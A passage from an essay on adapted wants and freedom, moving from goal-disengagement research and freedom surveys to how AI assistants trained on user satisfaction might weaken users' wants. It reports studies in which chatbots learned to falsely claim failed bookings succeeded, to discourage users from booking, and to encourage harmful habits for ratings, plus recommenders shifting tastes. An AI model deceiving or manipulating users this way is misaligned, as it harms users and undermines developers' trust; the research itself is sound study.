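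In *Giving Up on Unattainable Goals*, Wrosch, Miller and colleagues (2007) also looked at physical health. They gave 150 adults in Montreal a list of seven complaints, including migraine, stomach trouble and chronic sleeping problems. People who let go easily reported fewer of them (β = −0.24). The average person had about one complaint, with a standard deviation of 1.16, so people one standard deviation apart in how easily they let go differed by a little over a quarter of a complaint. Taking up new goals made no significant difference to the number. In a second sample, people who let go easily also had a more normal daily rhythm of the stress hormone cortisol, which is harder to explain as a habit of not complaining.

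### How large are the benefits?

*A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes* (Riddell, Sedikides and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,421 effect sizes from 235 studies of how people adjust their goals. The table gives the average correlations. "Ill-being" includes stress, anxiety and depression, while "functioning" and "impairment" concern physical health and social life.

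| Outcome | Letting go | Taking up a new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | −0.03 (not significant) | 0.26 |
| Ill-being | −0.12 | −0.21 |
| Functioning | −0.06 (not significant) | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Impairment | 0.16 | −0.15 (not significant) |
| Progress towards goals | −0.13 | 0.10 (not significant) |

So people who let go more easily are somewhat less distressed, but no happier or more satisfied with their lives. The correlation with distress, −0.12, is also small. If we split people into two halves by how easily they let go, about 54% of the half who let go more easily would have below-average distress, compared with about 46% of the other half (assuming both scores follow a bell curve). If we split them by how easily they take up new goals, about 58% of the half who do so more easily would have above-average wellbeing, compared with about 42% of the other half.

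This pattern loosely resembles the curfew resident's scores. Giving up her blocked wants ended her frustration, but she gained satisfied wants only by taking up the permitted pastimes. The comparison is limited because the psychologists measured moods and life satisfaction rather than counting desires. Still, the pattern suggests that Epictetus's training would leave a person calmer but not much happier unless it also gave her something to do. Epictetus would say that it did, since his students were supposed to put their effort into acting well.

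Riddell and colleagues also looked at flexibility, a general readiness to change one's goals to suit circumstances. This is roughly the skill that Terence Irwin attributes to Socrates' wise man. It has a stronger link with wellbeing (0.33) than either letting go or starting again. But flexible people also make more progress towards their goals (0.16), so they may be happier partly because they get more of what they want.

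### Does letting go cause the improvement?

Wrosch and colleagues wrote in 2003 that their findings could not establish cause and effect, because people who already felt well might find it easier to let go. Most later research has the same weakness. Only about 36% of the studies in the 2025 meta-analysis followed people over time or ran an experiment.

In that 36%, giving up goals still went with less ill-being (−0.12), and taking up new ones still went with more wellbeing (0.29). The link between giving up goals and impairment disappeared, which may mean that illness makes people give up goals rather than the other way round.

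However, higher wellbeing probably also makes people better at taking up new goals. Haase (2021) found that people with higher wellbeing later became better at taking up new goals, but not at letting go of old ones. Cheerful people may have more energy for starting things. The finding is a problem for the research as a whole, because wellbeing correlates more strongly with taking up new goals than with letting go of old ones.

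The results for letting go also vary. In *Individual differences in goal adjustment*, people who disengaged more easily had less positive emotion, lower self-esteem and less confidence in their abilities. Riddell and colleagues rate the overall evidence as low to moderate in quality, partly because findings differ so much between studies and journals may have favored positive results. Most participants lived in Western countries, so we know little about people raised in a tradition that encourages detachment.

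I think letting go of a hopeless goal probably relieves some distress, but it is much less clear when a goal is hopeless. In an announcement from Curtin University, Riddell said the next step was to find out when people should stick with a goal and when they should change course "without giving up too early".

### Goals that somebody could unblock

Wrosch and colleagues list many reasons why a goal may be out of reach, including lack of talent, ageing, divorce, bereavement and unemployment. Other people cause some of these, as when an employer makes someone retire. But on the questionnaire, people report only what they do if they "have to stop pursuing an important goal", not who put the obstacle there or whether it could be removed.

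The council therefore can't use this research to defend its curfew. At most, the studies suggest that residents who have given up on evenings out are less distressed than neighbours who still long for them under the same curfew. They don't compare either group with residents of a town that has repealed its curfew. *Linking Goal Progress and Subjective Well-Being* (2015), a separate meta-analysis of 108 samples, found that people who pursue their goals successfully tend to have higher wellbeing. A resident who gives up a goal that the council could have unblocked may gain some relief but lose the chance to achieve it.

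People may also react differently when somebody else blocks their aims. According to reactance theory, people resist restrictions on their freedom, and they resist more strongly the more that freedom matters to them. *We're all in this together*, a study of reactions to COVID-19 rules, gives a state-enforced curfew as an example. So a singer may find it harder to give up her choir because of a curfew than because she has lost her voice. Her resentment may do some good, because the council is more likely to repeal the curfew if residents keep complaining. A questionnaire about her own stress would record the harm her anger does her, but not its benefit to her neighbours.

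### Do people who let go feel freer?

Psychologists who study goals seldom ask people how free they feel. The closest measure in the 2003 research was the students' sense of control over their lives, measured with statements such as "What happens to me in the future mostly depends on me". Students who found it easy to let go of goals scored slightly higher, but only after the researchers adjusted for other factors. Without those adjustments, the correlation was 0.13, which could easily be chance in a sample of that size. Since *Individual differences in goal adjustment* found that people who let go had less confidence in their abilities, there isn't much evidence here that giving up goals makes people feel freer.

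Interviews about the British lockdowns suggest that feeling free depends on other things as well. All of the interviewees in *Pandemic lockdowns* had at first accepted the restrictions for the greater good, but some felt much more coerced than others. Many of those who felt most coerced complained that the rules were unclear and kept changing, and that they had no say in them. Some also thought the rules ignored problems such as overcrowding and poverty. These complaints were about who controlled them and how, which is closer to Berlin's question about the source of authority than to his question about how many doors are open.

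### Satisfied in Vietnam, dissatisfied in Greece

Gallup's *People Worldwide More Satisfied With Their Freedom in Life* (2026) reports on surveys in 138 countries in 2025. In the median country, 82% of adults were satisfied with their freedom to choose what they do with their lives, up from 71% in 2006, when Gallup began asking the question, and from a low of 65% in 2008.

Freedom House, an American organisation whose analysts rate each country's political rights and civil liberties, finds that freedom has declined over the same two decades. The two sources partly agree about which countries are free. People in the Nordic countries are highly satisfied, and Freedom House rates those countries as free. But in Cambodia, Vietnam, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, more than 90% of people say they are satisfied, although Freedom House gives all four countries very low scores. Greece scores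 well on the expert measures, but only 48% of Greeks are satisfied.

Adapted wants could explain the high figures. Perhaps many people in Vietnam have stopped wanting to start a political party or publish a newspaper critical of the government, or never thought of it, as the contented slave does not think of leaving. Rising expectations could explain some of the dissatisfaction in countries with more liberty. Since 2006, satisfaction has fallen by 16 percentage points in the United States, 15 in France and 13 in Britain.

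But we can't check this with the survey, because it has no questions about what people want or used to want. For example, across 29 countries in eastern Europe, the Balkans and the Caucasus, most of them once communist, median satisfaction rose from 49% in 2009 to 82% in 2025. In Albania, the country Charles Taylor contrasted with Britain, it has risen by 42 points since 2006. People's hopes may have run ahead of their opportunities after communism fell, and satisfaction may then have risen either because the opportunities caught up or because people got used to having less than they had hoped for.

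Gallup itself suggests another possibility, that people in very restricted countries may feel pressure to say they are satisfied. The question does not mention the government, which may make it safer to answer honestly than a question about the president, but a cautious person might still not risk it. Researchers can sometimes get round this by giving half the sample a list of harmless statements and the other half the same list plus a sensitive one, then asking everyone only how many they agree with. The difference between the two averages shows what share of people agree with the sensitive statement, without exposing anyone. Gallup asks its question directly, so we can't tell how much of the 90% is due to caution.

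The simplest explanation is that Gallup and Freedom House are measuring different things. Someone in Hanoi, like a subject of Berlin's easygoing despot, may be able to choose her job, her husband and how she spends her evenings, but have no say in who governs her. She could be satisfied with her freedom to choose what she does with her life, and tell Gallup so, without having adapted to anything or being afraid of anyone.

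Satisfaction with freedom is also strongly related to how people feel about their household finances, according to Gallup. This may help explain why satisfaction has fallen by 22 points in Greece since 2006, the largest drop in any country measured. A Greek may be free to vote, protest and criticise the government but unable to afford to leave her parents' flat. Berlin and many later theorists of negative liberty disagreed about whether such a person is unfree or only poor. If lack of money does make people unfree, some dissatisfied Greeks have noticed a real loss of liberty that the experts' index leaves out.

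Differences in meaning and money therefore explain at least some of the gap, even if nobody has adapted. Some people may still have adapted, and it would be surprising if nobody had in the most repressive countries.

### Why a survey can't settle what freedom is

The World Happiness Report uses answers to Gallup's question to measure freedom to make life choices, one of six variables that together account for more than three-quarters of the variation in average life evaluations across countries and years. The question measures how satisfied people are with their freedom, so this finding doesn't show that giving people more options makes them happier. The same people also rate their lives in the same survey, and a good mood could raise both answers.

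If Gallup had interviewed the curfew resident, she would probably have said she was dissatisfied at first, and satisfied once she stopped wanting to go out in the evening or the curfew was repealed. Freedom House would have given her town the same poor rating before and after her wishes changed, and a better one after repeal. A follower of Hobbes could reasonably prefer Gallup's result, because Hobbes considers her free once nobody blocks what she wants to do, and she is well placed to know whether anybody does. Berlin would prefer Freedom House's result, because he also counts the options she doesn't want.

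More data would not help Berlin and the follower of Hobbes agree. If 95% of the slaves on an estate said they were satisfied with their freedom, and further research showed that they were neither frightened nor lying, the follower of Hobbes would take that as good evidence that most of them were free, while Berlin would take it as evidence of what slavery had done to them.

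## Could an AI reduce its users' unmet wants by weakening them?

When a company trains an AI system on its users' satisfaction, the system learns to do whatever raises the score, whereas Gallup gains nothing when the people it interviews become more satisfied. Suppose the company counts the unfulfilled wants its users still have. The system can reduce that number by fulfilling wants or by making them fade, and, as in the curfew example, the number alone doesn't show which it did.

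This incentive requires only that users' wants depend partly on what the system tells them and that some wants are easier to weaken than to fulfil. During training, developers let a system try many responses, score the results and adjust it so that high-scoring responses become more likely. If putting a user off an idea leaves her with fewer unmet wants than helping her carry it out, the system will come to put people off more often. Nobody has to intend this, whereas Berlin's tyrant conditions his subjects on purpose.

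### Ten wants in four weeks

Suppose a user has ten unmet wants, such as learning Portuguese, seeing her brother more often and getting a refund from an airline. Each week, an assistant can either fulfil two of them or talk her out of five. It would need five weeks to fulfil all ten, but only two weeks to talk her out of them.

| What the assistant does | Wants fulfilled | Wants she gives up | Unmet wants at the end | Original ten never fulfilled |
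|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fulfils two a week | 8 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Talks her out of five a week | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Fulfils two a week for three weeks, then talks her out of the rest | 6 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

A developer who counts a user's unmet wants at the end will prefer dissuasion, which leaves none, to fulfilment, which leaves two. If the developer instead checks the user's original list, fulfilment does better because it leaves two of those wants unfulfilled, while dissuasion leaves ten. The mixed strategy also ends with no unmet wants, so an assistant judged only by the final count has no reason to fulfil six of the user's wants rather than none.

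Counting more often makes this worse. If the developer adds up the unmet wants left at the end of each week, fulfilling them gives 8 + 6 + 4 + 2 = 20, the mixed strategy gives 18, and dissuasion gives 5 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 5. An assistant trained to keep this total low does best by starting to talk the user out of her wants in the first week.

The result depends on how persuasive the assistant is. If it could talk her out of only one want a week, she would still have six after four weeks, and the assistant would do better on either score by fulfilling her wants. So the incentive to weaken wants grows if systems' ability to persuade people improves faster than their ability to get things done.

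Talking someone out of a want can help her. If she wants to stay at a hotel that has closed down, telling her this ends the want and saves her a journey, although it would count as a failure if we judged by her original list of wants. But if we count only the wants still unmet at the end, an assistant gets as much credit for ending her wish to see her brother by falsely convincing her that he finds her tiresome.

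### Russell's warning

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, raised this problem in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). It affects his own proposal to build machines that learn what people want and help them get it. *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a reader's summary of the last third of the book, lists the risk that such a machine might change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. Russell also worried about systems already in use. The notes to his 80,000 Hours podcast interview give his example of YouTube's recommender, which reportedly nudged users towards extreme political views because that made them easier to keep.

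According to *Are Humans 'Human Compatible'?*, a forum review of the book, Russell also asks whether someone who prefers A to B could ever sensibly choose to start preferring B. Sometimes she could. The smoker who disowns her craving would gladly lose it, and a prisoner who knows he will never be released might choose to care more about gardening. But these reasons for people to change their own preferences don't justify a machine changing them without asking.

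*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024), which Russell co-wrote, gives an example closer to renunciation. Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse later requests for unhealthy food. In training, the assistant has learned that soothing people's worries about their health satisfies them more than continually encouraging good habits. It therefore reassures her and supports her unhealthy eating, and she ends up truly satisfied. She no longer has an unmet wish to eat better, but only because she has lost the wish itself.

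Alice is imaginary, but Carroll and colleagues compare her case with methods that developers use. When developers train a chatbot on human feedback, for example, people usually compare its responses after reading them. The researchers point out that this resembles scoring the system by the preferences a person has at the end, after the system could have influenced them.

Training an assistant to care only about immediate results sometimes removes its incentive to weaken a user's wants. Suppose a user has ten unmet wants, and the assistant needs three weeks to win her trust before it can talk her out of all ten in the fourth. With this approach, she still has ten unmet wants after three weeks and none after four. If the assistant helps her fulfill her wants instead, she has four unmet wants after three weeks and two after four. Scoring the assistant over three weeks would therefore remove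 the incentive to talk her out of her wants, but scoring it over four would create it.

The paper proves a general version of this for simple cases in which a person can have one of two sets of preferences and cannot change back once the system has changed them. Suppose the system is scored at each moment by the preferences the person has then. If its long-run average score would be higher after the change than it could be without it, the best policy over a long enough period is to change the person's preferences. This can also be the best policy over a short period. In the original example, the user has five unmet wants after the assistant spends a week dissuading her and eight after it spends a week fulfilling her wants, so even a system optimized for only one week would do better by dissuading her.

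### What simulated recommenders learned

A score can reward changing people's wants even if no system ever learns to do it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive "present" if some behaviour would improve a system's performance. The incentive is "revealed" if the system would learn that behaviour given enough capacity and experience, and "hidden" otherwise. The system "pursues" the incentive if it behaves that way. The ten-wants example shows only that an incentive is present.

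Krueger and colleagues noted that a recommender can predict clicks more accurately by understanding its users better or by making them more predictable. A system trained on human feedback could likewise do better by making people's preferences easier to satisfy. To find out when a system acts on such incentives, they gave a program two random numbers to predict in each round. The best guess for both was zero, but guessing above 0.5 for one of them made the other easier to predict later. With ordinary training, the program guessed zero. The researchers then trained several copies side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Programs trained this way could learn to make a worse guess now so that later predictions would be easier.

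In a simulated news service, the same training method made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. The developers of a real service could reveal an incentive to shift users' interests by changing how they train a system, even if they score it the same way. But the researchers designed their simulation so that interests could drift, so it doesn't show how often this happens to real readers. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) describes a similar result, in which a standard learning algorithm learned to make recommendations that altered simulated users' tastes.

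Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, measured how much a recommender's score depends on whether it is judged by users' current or original tastes. Their simulated users gradually adopted tastes that better suited what they expected to be shown, much as the fox adjusted to the grapes he could reach. A recommender trained for long-term engagement used this to move nearly everyone towards the same narrow range of content. It scored 7.49 by the tastes users had at each moment. The same recommendations scored −0.08 by the tastes users had started with, so on average they had no value by that standard. A recommender that optimized only for the next choice scored lower on current tastes (5.71) but higher on the original ones (1.99).

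The difference between 7.49 and −0.08 corresponds to the difference between 0 and 10 in the ten-wants example. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which the recommender would act on its incentive, and they say not every real setting will be like this.

The users in the 2022 simulation also ended up wanting different things rather than wanting less. In that model, the value of an item is $u \cdot x$, where $u$ represents the user's preferences and $x$ the item. If a user stopped wanting anything, $u$ would be zero and so would the recommender's score, whatever it showed her. A recommender scored on engagement therefore gains by strengthening the wants it can serve, like the council that teaches residents to love the permitted pastimes. A system would gain by leaving people with fewer wants only if its score counted failures, such as complaints, unresolved requests or bad ratings.

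Strengthening one want can weaken another, though. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a recommender that promotes short, fast videos because people enjoy them immediately, and in time leaves them less interested in anything long. The paper concludes that systems should be limited in how far and how fast they may shift people's preferences.

*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that platforms treat clicks and viewing time as evidence of what people value, although quick reactions are easier to predict than considered preferences. The recommendations then influence users' behaviour, which becomes the next round of training data. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) restates the incentive to move users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy, and adds that flattery could make a badly aligned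 system harder to detect. These arguments are good reasons to look for the behaviour in real systems, but they don't show that it occurs.

### Chatbots trained to please

The closest experiment to the ten-wants example involved a chatbot that could not do what its users asked. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the user asked the chatbot to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, and the booking tool always failed. Users couldn't see the error and tended to give bad ratings if the chatbot mentioned it.

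The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the chatbot from learning to lie, but it instead learned to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Because it could not fulfil any of their requests, even a weak ability to dissuade them was useful.

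This shows that training on ratings can produce dissuasion, but not that the dissuasion weakened anyone's wants. The researchers measured how the simulated users rated the replies, and a person who gave the same rating might be grateful for the warning about the weather and still long to see New York. The error message also included an instruction not to suggest booking after a failure, which may have made changing the subject more natural, although it did not call for casting doubt on the trip.

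Williams and colleagues describe their results cautiously too. They call the behaviour "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper, more lasting influence, such as changing someone's preferences or values.

In another of their settings, simulated users, many with conflicting wants, told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as gambling or smoking. One had smoked for more than 25 years, had just learned he had high blood pressure, and asked whether it was too late to quit. The simulation gave high ratings to chatbots that encouraged users like him, so the models learned to support the habit. If a real smoker took such advice, his wish to quit might fade, which would resolve the conflict in the wrong direction. But the experiment didn't follow anyone long enough to test this.

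When only 2% of the simulated users would reward harmful encouragement, the models also learned to recognise those users and gave the others appropriate advice. The trained models often did no worse than before training on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. When the researchers had a model write out its reasoning first, it nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. This reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer, but it suggests that a system could talk people out of their wants while producing reasoning that presents this as good for them.

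These models are much smaller than the ones people use today, and no real users took part. The experiment is evidence about what this type of training can produce, not about how current assistants behave.

### A week of real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated method to analyse 1.5 million real Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace her value judgments with the assistant's, or lead her to act against her own values. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

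The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any of the three kinds appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

The researchers also found signs that some of these risks had led to harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and some had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of them. In 0.018%, users had acted in ways that didn't fit their values. Some had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and immediately regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". The researchers detected no case in the December sample of a user taking on value judgments that were not her own. They warn that this doesn't show there were none, because people may not notice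 such a change, or may not return to the chat to mention it.

This is evidence that an assistant can influence what people believe and do, and some of the conversations may have changed what users wanted too. When Claude told users that a partner was toxic and that they should leave, for instance, some may have stopped wanting to save the relationship. But the most common way of distorting beliefs was to agree enthusiastically with what users already thought, which seems more likely to inflate their hopes and fears than to make them want less.

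The ratings show why developers should be careful about training on approval. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were also above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values. Users apparently give lower ratings out of regret only when they have noticed something to regret.

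Sharma and colleagues then tested a preference model, a program that predicts which responses people will prefer and that developers use to train assistants. They had Claude write up to 32 responses to each of 360 invented prompts and let the preference model choose the best. The share of disempowering responses among those chosen changed little as the number of options grew. This suggests that, on these prompts, the training signal did little to discourage such responses but didn't strongly encourage them.

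Even a perfect version of this study could have missed an assistant that weakened its users' wants. The researchers analysed each conversation separately, and a want may fade over several weeks. Their definition of empowerment also doesn't depend on whether people get what they value. They say that a prisoner can be empowered within his situation if he understands it and acts from his own values, which Epictetus could have accepted. By this definition, someone who values close friendships but lives far from her friends can also be empowered. If an assistant gradually reconciled her to being alone, the researchers would count this as a harm only if her new attitude was inauthentic, which a single conversation might not reveal.

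None of these studies found a system that had learned to improve its score by weakening real people's wants, but most were not designed to find one. A better test would record what people wanted before they began using an assistant, then randomly assign them to systems trained on different scores. Several weeks later, the researchers would check which of those wants people had fulfilled and which they had given up. They could also offer people some of the things they had stopped asking for. If a user eagerly accepts an airline refund she had stopped mentioning, she still wanted it and had only learned that asking was no use.

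## What would an AI have to aim at to serve its users?

If a developer scores an assistant by how few unmet wants its users have, the developer rewards it for making those wants fade. Researchers have proposed several other objectives, and one useful way to compare them is to ask whether the assistant would score well if a user merely stopped wanting things. If it wouldn't, it has one less reason to weaken her wants, but it might still weaken them by accident, and it might not help her much.

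### Scoring by the original wants

The most obvious remedy is to score the assistant by a list of what the user wanted at the start. This objective passes the test easily, because an unmet want still counts as a failure even if she has given it up.

The drawback of serving a user's original preferences is that the assistant ignores real changes of mind. In their 2024 paper on changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, who approves of his own unhealthy habits of thought when a therapy chatbot learns his preferences. The chatbot would keep encouraging these habits even if he would otherwise have come to question them. They also imagine Bob, who starts out as a conspiracy theorist. If he lost interest in conspiracies, a system scored by his original preferences would get its highest score by converting him back. Relearning his preferences every few months might not help, because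 the system would have kept him as he was and he would still want the same things.

The third example, adapted from Parfit, is Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy. Once he becomes one, he will hate it. An assistant scored on how well it serves his original ambition would push him into poetry and then keep encouraging him to write.

We could let users edit their lists of wants, but then the assistant could raise its score by persuading them to cross off wants that are hard to satisfy or add easy ones, depending on the scoring rule.

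### What would she have wanted anyway?

A less rigid standard is what the user would have come to want without the system. Carroll and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to recommenders. Ideally, they would have used the tastes a person would develop if she could see everything on offer and judge it for herself. Nobody can observe that, so they approximated it with simulated users who received random recommendations. They then trained a recommender on the sum of three scores for its choices, based on users' current tastes, their original tastes and the "natural" tastes estimated from the simulation.

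| Tastes used to judge the recommendations | Trained on current tastes only | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Original | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The new recommender scored about 30% lower on current tastes and far better on the other two. Since the researchers trained it on all three, this shows that a recommender can learn to meet such a standard, but not that the standard is right. It did almost as well when they trained it on a model of users built only from past choices, which is encouraging because a real company can't see its users' tastes directly. But all the users were simulated, and the researchers assumed they knew how tastes lead to choices.

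An assistant trained this way would gain less by weakening a want that would otherwise have lasted, but it could still score well by weakening one that would have faded anyway. Suppose that, without any AI, the curfew resident would have resigned herself within a year to staying in. Her "natural" preferences, which exclude the AI's influence but not that of the police, would then be resigned ones. An assistant that soothed her into resignation would match them perfectly.

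This standard can also count against an assistant that changes people for the better. Carroll and colleagues accept that some of the shifts they penalise may be harmless.

### Removing the incentive to influence her

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to remove an AI's incentive to change people's preferences, without deciding which preferences are good. They illustrate their method with a program rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. A short path would earn 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the program could push him into the river. An ordinary program pushes him in. Theirs works out what each action would earn if the person stayed where he was. Pushing him then gains nothing, so the program goes the long way. If he falls in by himself, it takes the short path.

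The same method could treat a user's wants the way it treats the person's position. When the assistant considers talking her out of five wants, it would calculate its score as if she still had them, so it would gain nothing, whereas fulfilling two would earn it credit for two. If she loses interest in Portuguese for her own reasons, the assistant can stop sending her lessons. An assistant scored by her original list would have no reason to stop.

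However, the assistant will also accept a loss that it caused by accident. Farquhar and colleagues tried the method in the simulated news service that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike had used. Users' interests still drifted, but more slowly than before and with no meaningful drop in accuracy. The simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their interests somewhat.

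The method is therefore safe only if preferences are what the researchers call "stable", meaning that they are unlikely to be changed in harmful ways unless something is trying to change them. The researchers suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already hear arguments from many sides. The preferences of a lonely user who talks mostly to one assistant may be easier to change. If the assistant mentions the price of flights every time she talks about visiting her brother, she may give up on the visit, even though the assistant had nothing to gain.

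### Eight objectives compared

In the 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives for an AI whose user's preferences can change. Some aimed to satisfy the user's original, current, final or natural preferences, or a single set that somebody had decided was correct. Another counted only immediate results, and another ruled out any influence on her preferences. Each objective could either reward undesirable influence or make the system so cautious that doing nothing was often best.

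The eighth was their own attempt to avoid both problems. They would allow a policy only if every set of preferences the person could come to have ranks it at least as high as having no AI. Among the allowed policies, they would choose one that no other improves on. An assistant following this rule could find the curfew resident a lunchtime choir, provided her resigned self would not mind, but it could not console her into resignation if her present self would object.

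But it lets any possible self veto a policy. In another version of Bob's story, he starts with no taste for conspiracy theories and would hate to be shown any, but he would want nothing else if the system converted him. The only policy that both the original Bob and the converted Bob would accept is to do nothing. A teacher could face the same problem if one possible version of a pupil preferred to stay ignorant.

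The researchers built these examples to show that each objective can fail, so the examples aren't evidence of how often failures would happen in practice. They also assumed that the designer knows exactly the person's preferences and how they would change, which makes the problem easier than it is.

They also point out that the same mathematics, interpreted differently, can describe either influence we would condemn or influence we would welcome. If so, no formula based only on preferences and how they change can always distinguish conditioning from education.

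### Increasing what she can do

An assistant could instead aim to increase what its user is able to do, whatever she wants. Researchers call this "empowerment", and the usual measures come from information theory. One of these, channel capacity, is the greatest amount of information that her choice of action could carry about what happens next. It equals one bit if she can bring about either of two outcomes with certainty, and rises by one bit each time the number of such outcomes doubles.

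Channel capacity is hard to calculate, so recent work often uses effective empowerment, which measures the information in the choices a person actually makes. This difference matters for renunciation. Suppose the curfew resident is equally likely to choose any activity that she wants and that nobody blocks, and each activity leads to a different evening.

| | Channel capacity (bits) | Effective empowerment (bits) |
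|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2.81 | 1.00 |
| After renunciation | 2.81 | 1.00 |
| After conditioning to want all seven permitted activities | 2.81 | 2.81 |
| After repeal | 3.32 | 2.32 |

Renunciation raises neither score, so both measures pass the test. But effective empowerment scores conditioning higher than repealing the curfew, because a woman who does seven different things in the evening makes more varied choices than one who does five. A woman who had renounced her evenings out before the repeal would stay at 1 bit of effective empowerment. Channel capacity depends only on how many outcomes she could bring about, so it behaves like the count of open options.

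Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure that is closer to Berlin's open doors. Channel capacity, they object, has no clear connection with achieving goals. They start with a wide range of goals a person might have, and ask how likely she would be to achieve each one if she had it, with a discount for delay. If $C_g$ is this discounted probability for goal $g$, her power is

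$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^2.$$

Squaring the probabilities makes reliable options count for more. If the ten evening activities are the possible goals and we ignore delay, the formula gives the same figures as channel capacity in the table. The AI forms no beliefs about which goals she actually has, so it gains nothing when she drops one. An earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), similarly defines power as a person's ability to bring about whatever they might desire. This is close to Sugden's view of opportunity.

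The formula also depends on how the person would behave if she had the goal. If an assistant convinced her that she was too old to learn a language, she might not try properly even if she wanted to, and her score would fall. But if it made Portugal seem dull while leaving her abilities and options intact, her score would not change. The assistant would therefore have no reason to put her off on purpose, but also no reason to avoid doing so by accident.

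Heitzig and Potham hope that an AI could be both safe and useful without knowing what anyone wants. They argue, for example, that it would follow orders because a person can achieve more of the goals she might have when it does. The argument is theoretical so far, and they leave testing to a companion paper. Someone also has to choose the list of possible goals, which again raises the problem of what counts as one option. They suggest deriving the list from what language models have learned about human goals in general. But a model trained on the writings of people who had all grown used to a curfew might leave out goals that require going out at night, such as attending choir practice.

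### An assistant that stops at the decision

The best evidence that empowerment can be useful in practice comes from programming. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant trained to write the predictable part of a program and stop where the programmer probably had a real choice to make. During training, a language model estimated how predictable each stretch of code was, and the assistant learned to suggest the longest stretch that was still predictable enough. The researchers reasoned that a programmer has little influence over the result when she writes obvious code, so she loses little if the assistant writes it for her.

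Eighteen people tried this new assistant and an ordinary one without knowing which was which, and 78% preferred the new one (p = 0.015). It made fewer suggestions (about 208 per person, against 333), and they were about half as long, but people accepted a larger share of them (8.1% against 6.2%). The difference in how relevant people found the suggestions could easily have been chance.

The assistant learned from a fixed collection of programs, so it could not improve its score by changing what programmers wanted. This is an advantage over training on users' ratings. But the study covered only short competitive programming problems, and nobody used the assistant for more than 15 minutes. The method could also work badly outside programming. A woman who has given up on going out is predictable, so an assistant that took over her obvious choices might fill her calendar with evenings at home.

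Increasing one person's options can reduce someone else's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), Yang, Cakmak and colleagues put a user, a bystander and an assistant in small simulated mazes with movable boxes, and trained the assistant to increase the user's effective empowerment. In 27% to 56% of the mazes, depending on what the assistant could do, the bystander had less influence over what happened than with an assistant that acted at random. Sometimes the assistant blocked a passage, and sometimes it left the bystander trapped in a corner where the user had no reason to go.

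An assistant that inferred the user's goal and pursued it did more harm to bystanders, in 49% to 96% of the mazes. The highest figure came when the assistant could freeze the bystander for a few moves. So the results don't favour going back to satisfying wants. An assistant rewarded equally for the user's and the bystander's empowerment often left the bystander better off, but the user reached fewer of her goals.

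Heitzig and Potham's formula for combining people's power gives more weight to those who have little. With its adjustable parameter set to 1, two people with 2 bits of power each have a combined score of 1. If one gains a bit and the other loses a bit, the score falls to about 0.68, whereas a simple sum would stay at 4. An assistant scored this way would not shut the neighbours in so that its user could go to choir practice.

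### Norms for an assistant's role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that the basic standard for judging an AI should be norms suited to its role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, rather than preferences. The people affected would negotiate and agree on these norms. One reason to look beyond preferences, according to *Constructive Alignment*, is that people have them at several levels, from passing impulses to lasting commitments, and it is unclear which level an AI should obey.

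A norm can forbid behavior that a score would reward. A good travel agent may tell a client that a hotel has closed, but may not disparage New York because the booking system is broken, whether or not the client still wants to go afterwards. An assistant judged by such a norm gets no credit when a user's want disappears.

But whether role norms pass the test depends on what they require. A prison might want an assistant that keeps prisoners calm, and a company might define good service as few complaints. Negotiating the norms would help, but people who have grown used to a curfew may readily agree to an assistant that keeps them used to it. Developers also need a way to check whether the assistant has followed the norms. If they rely on users' ratings, the assistant can again get better ratings by changing what users think. A reviewer who reads the conversations and knows what the user originally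 asked for would be harder to influence, but also more intrusive.

### When letting go serves the user

An assistant that never helped anyone give up a want would serve some people badly. Suppose a man can never run another marathon because of a knee injury, and he asks an assistant to help him stop minding. The assistant might help him grieve, find out what he liked about running and look for it elsewhere. Research on goal disengagement suggests that letting go may bring him some relief and a new goal may do him more good.

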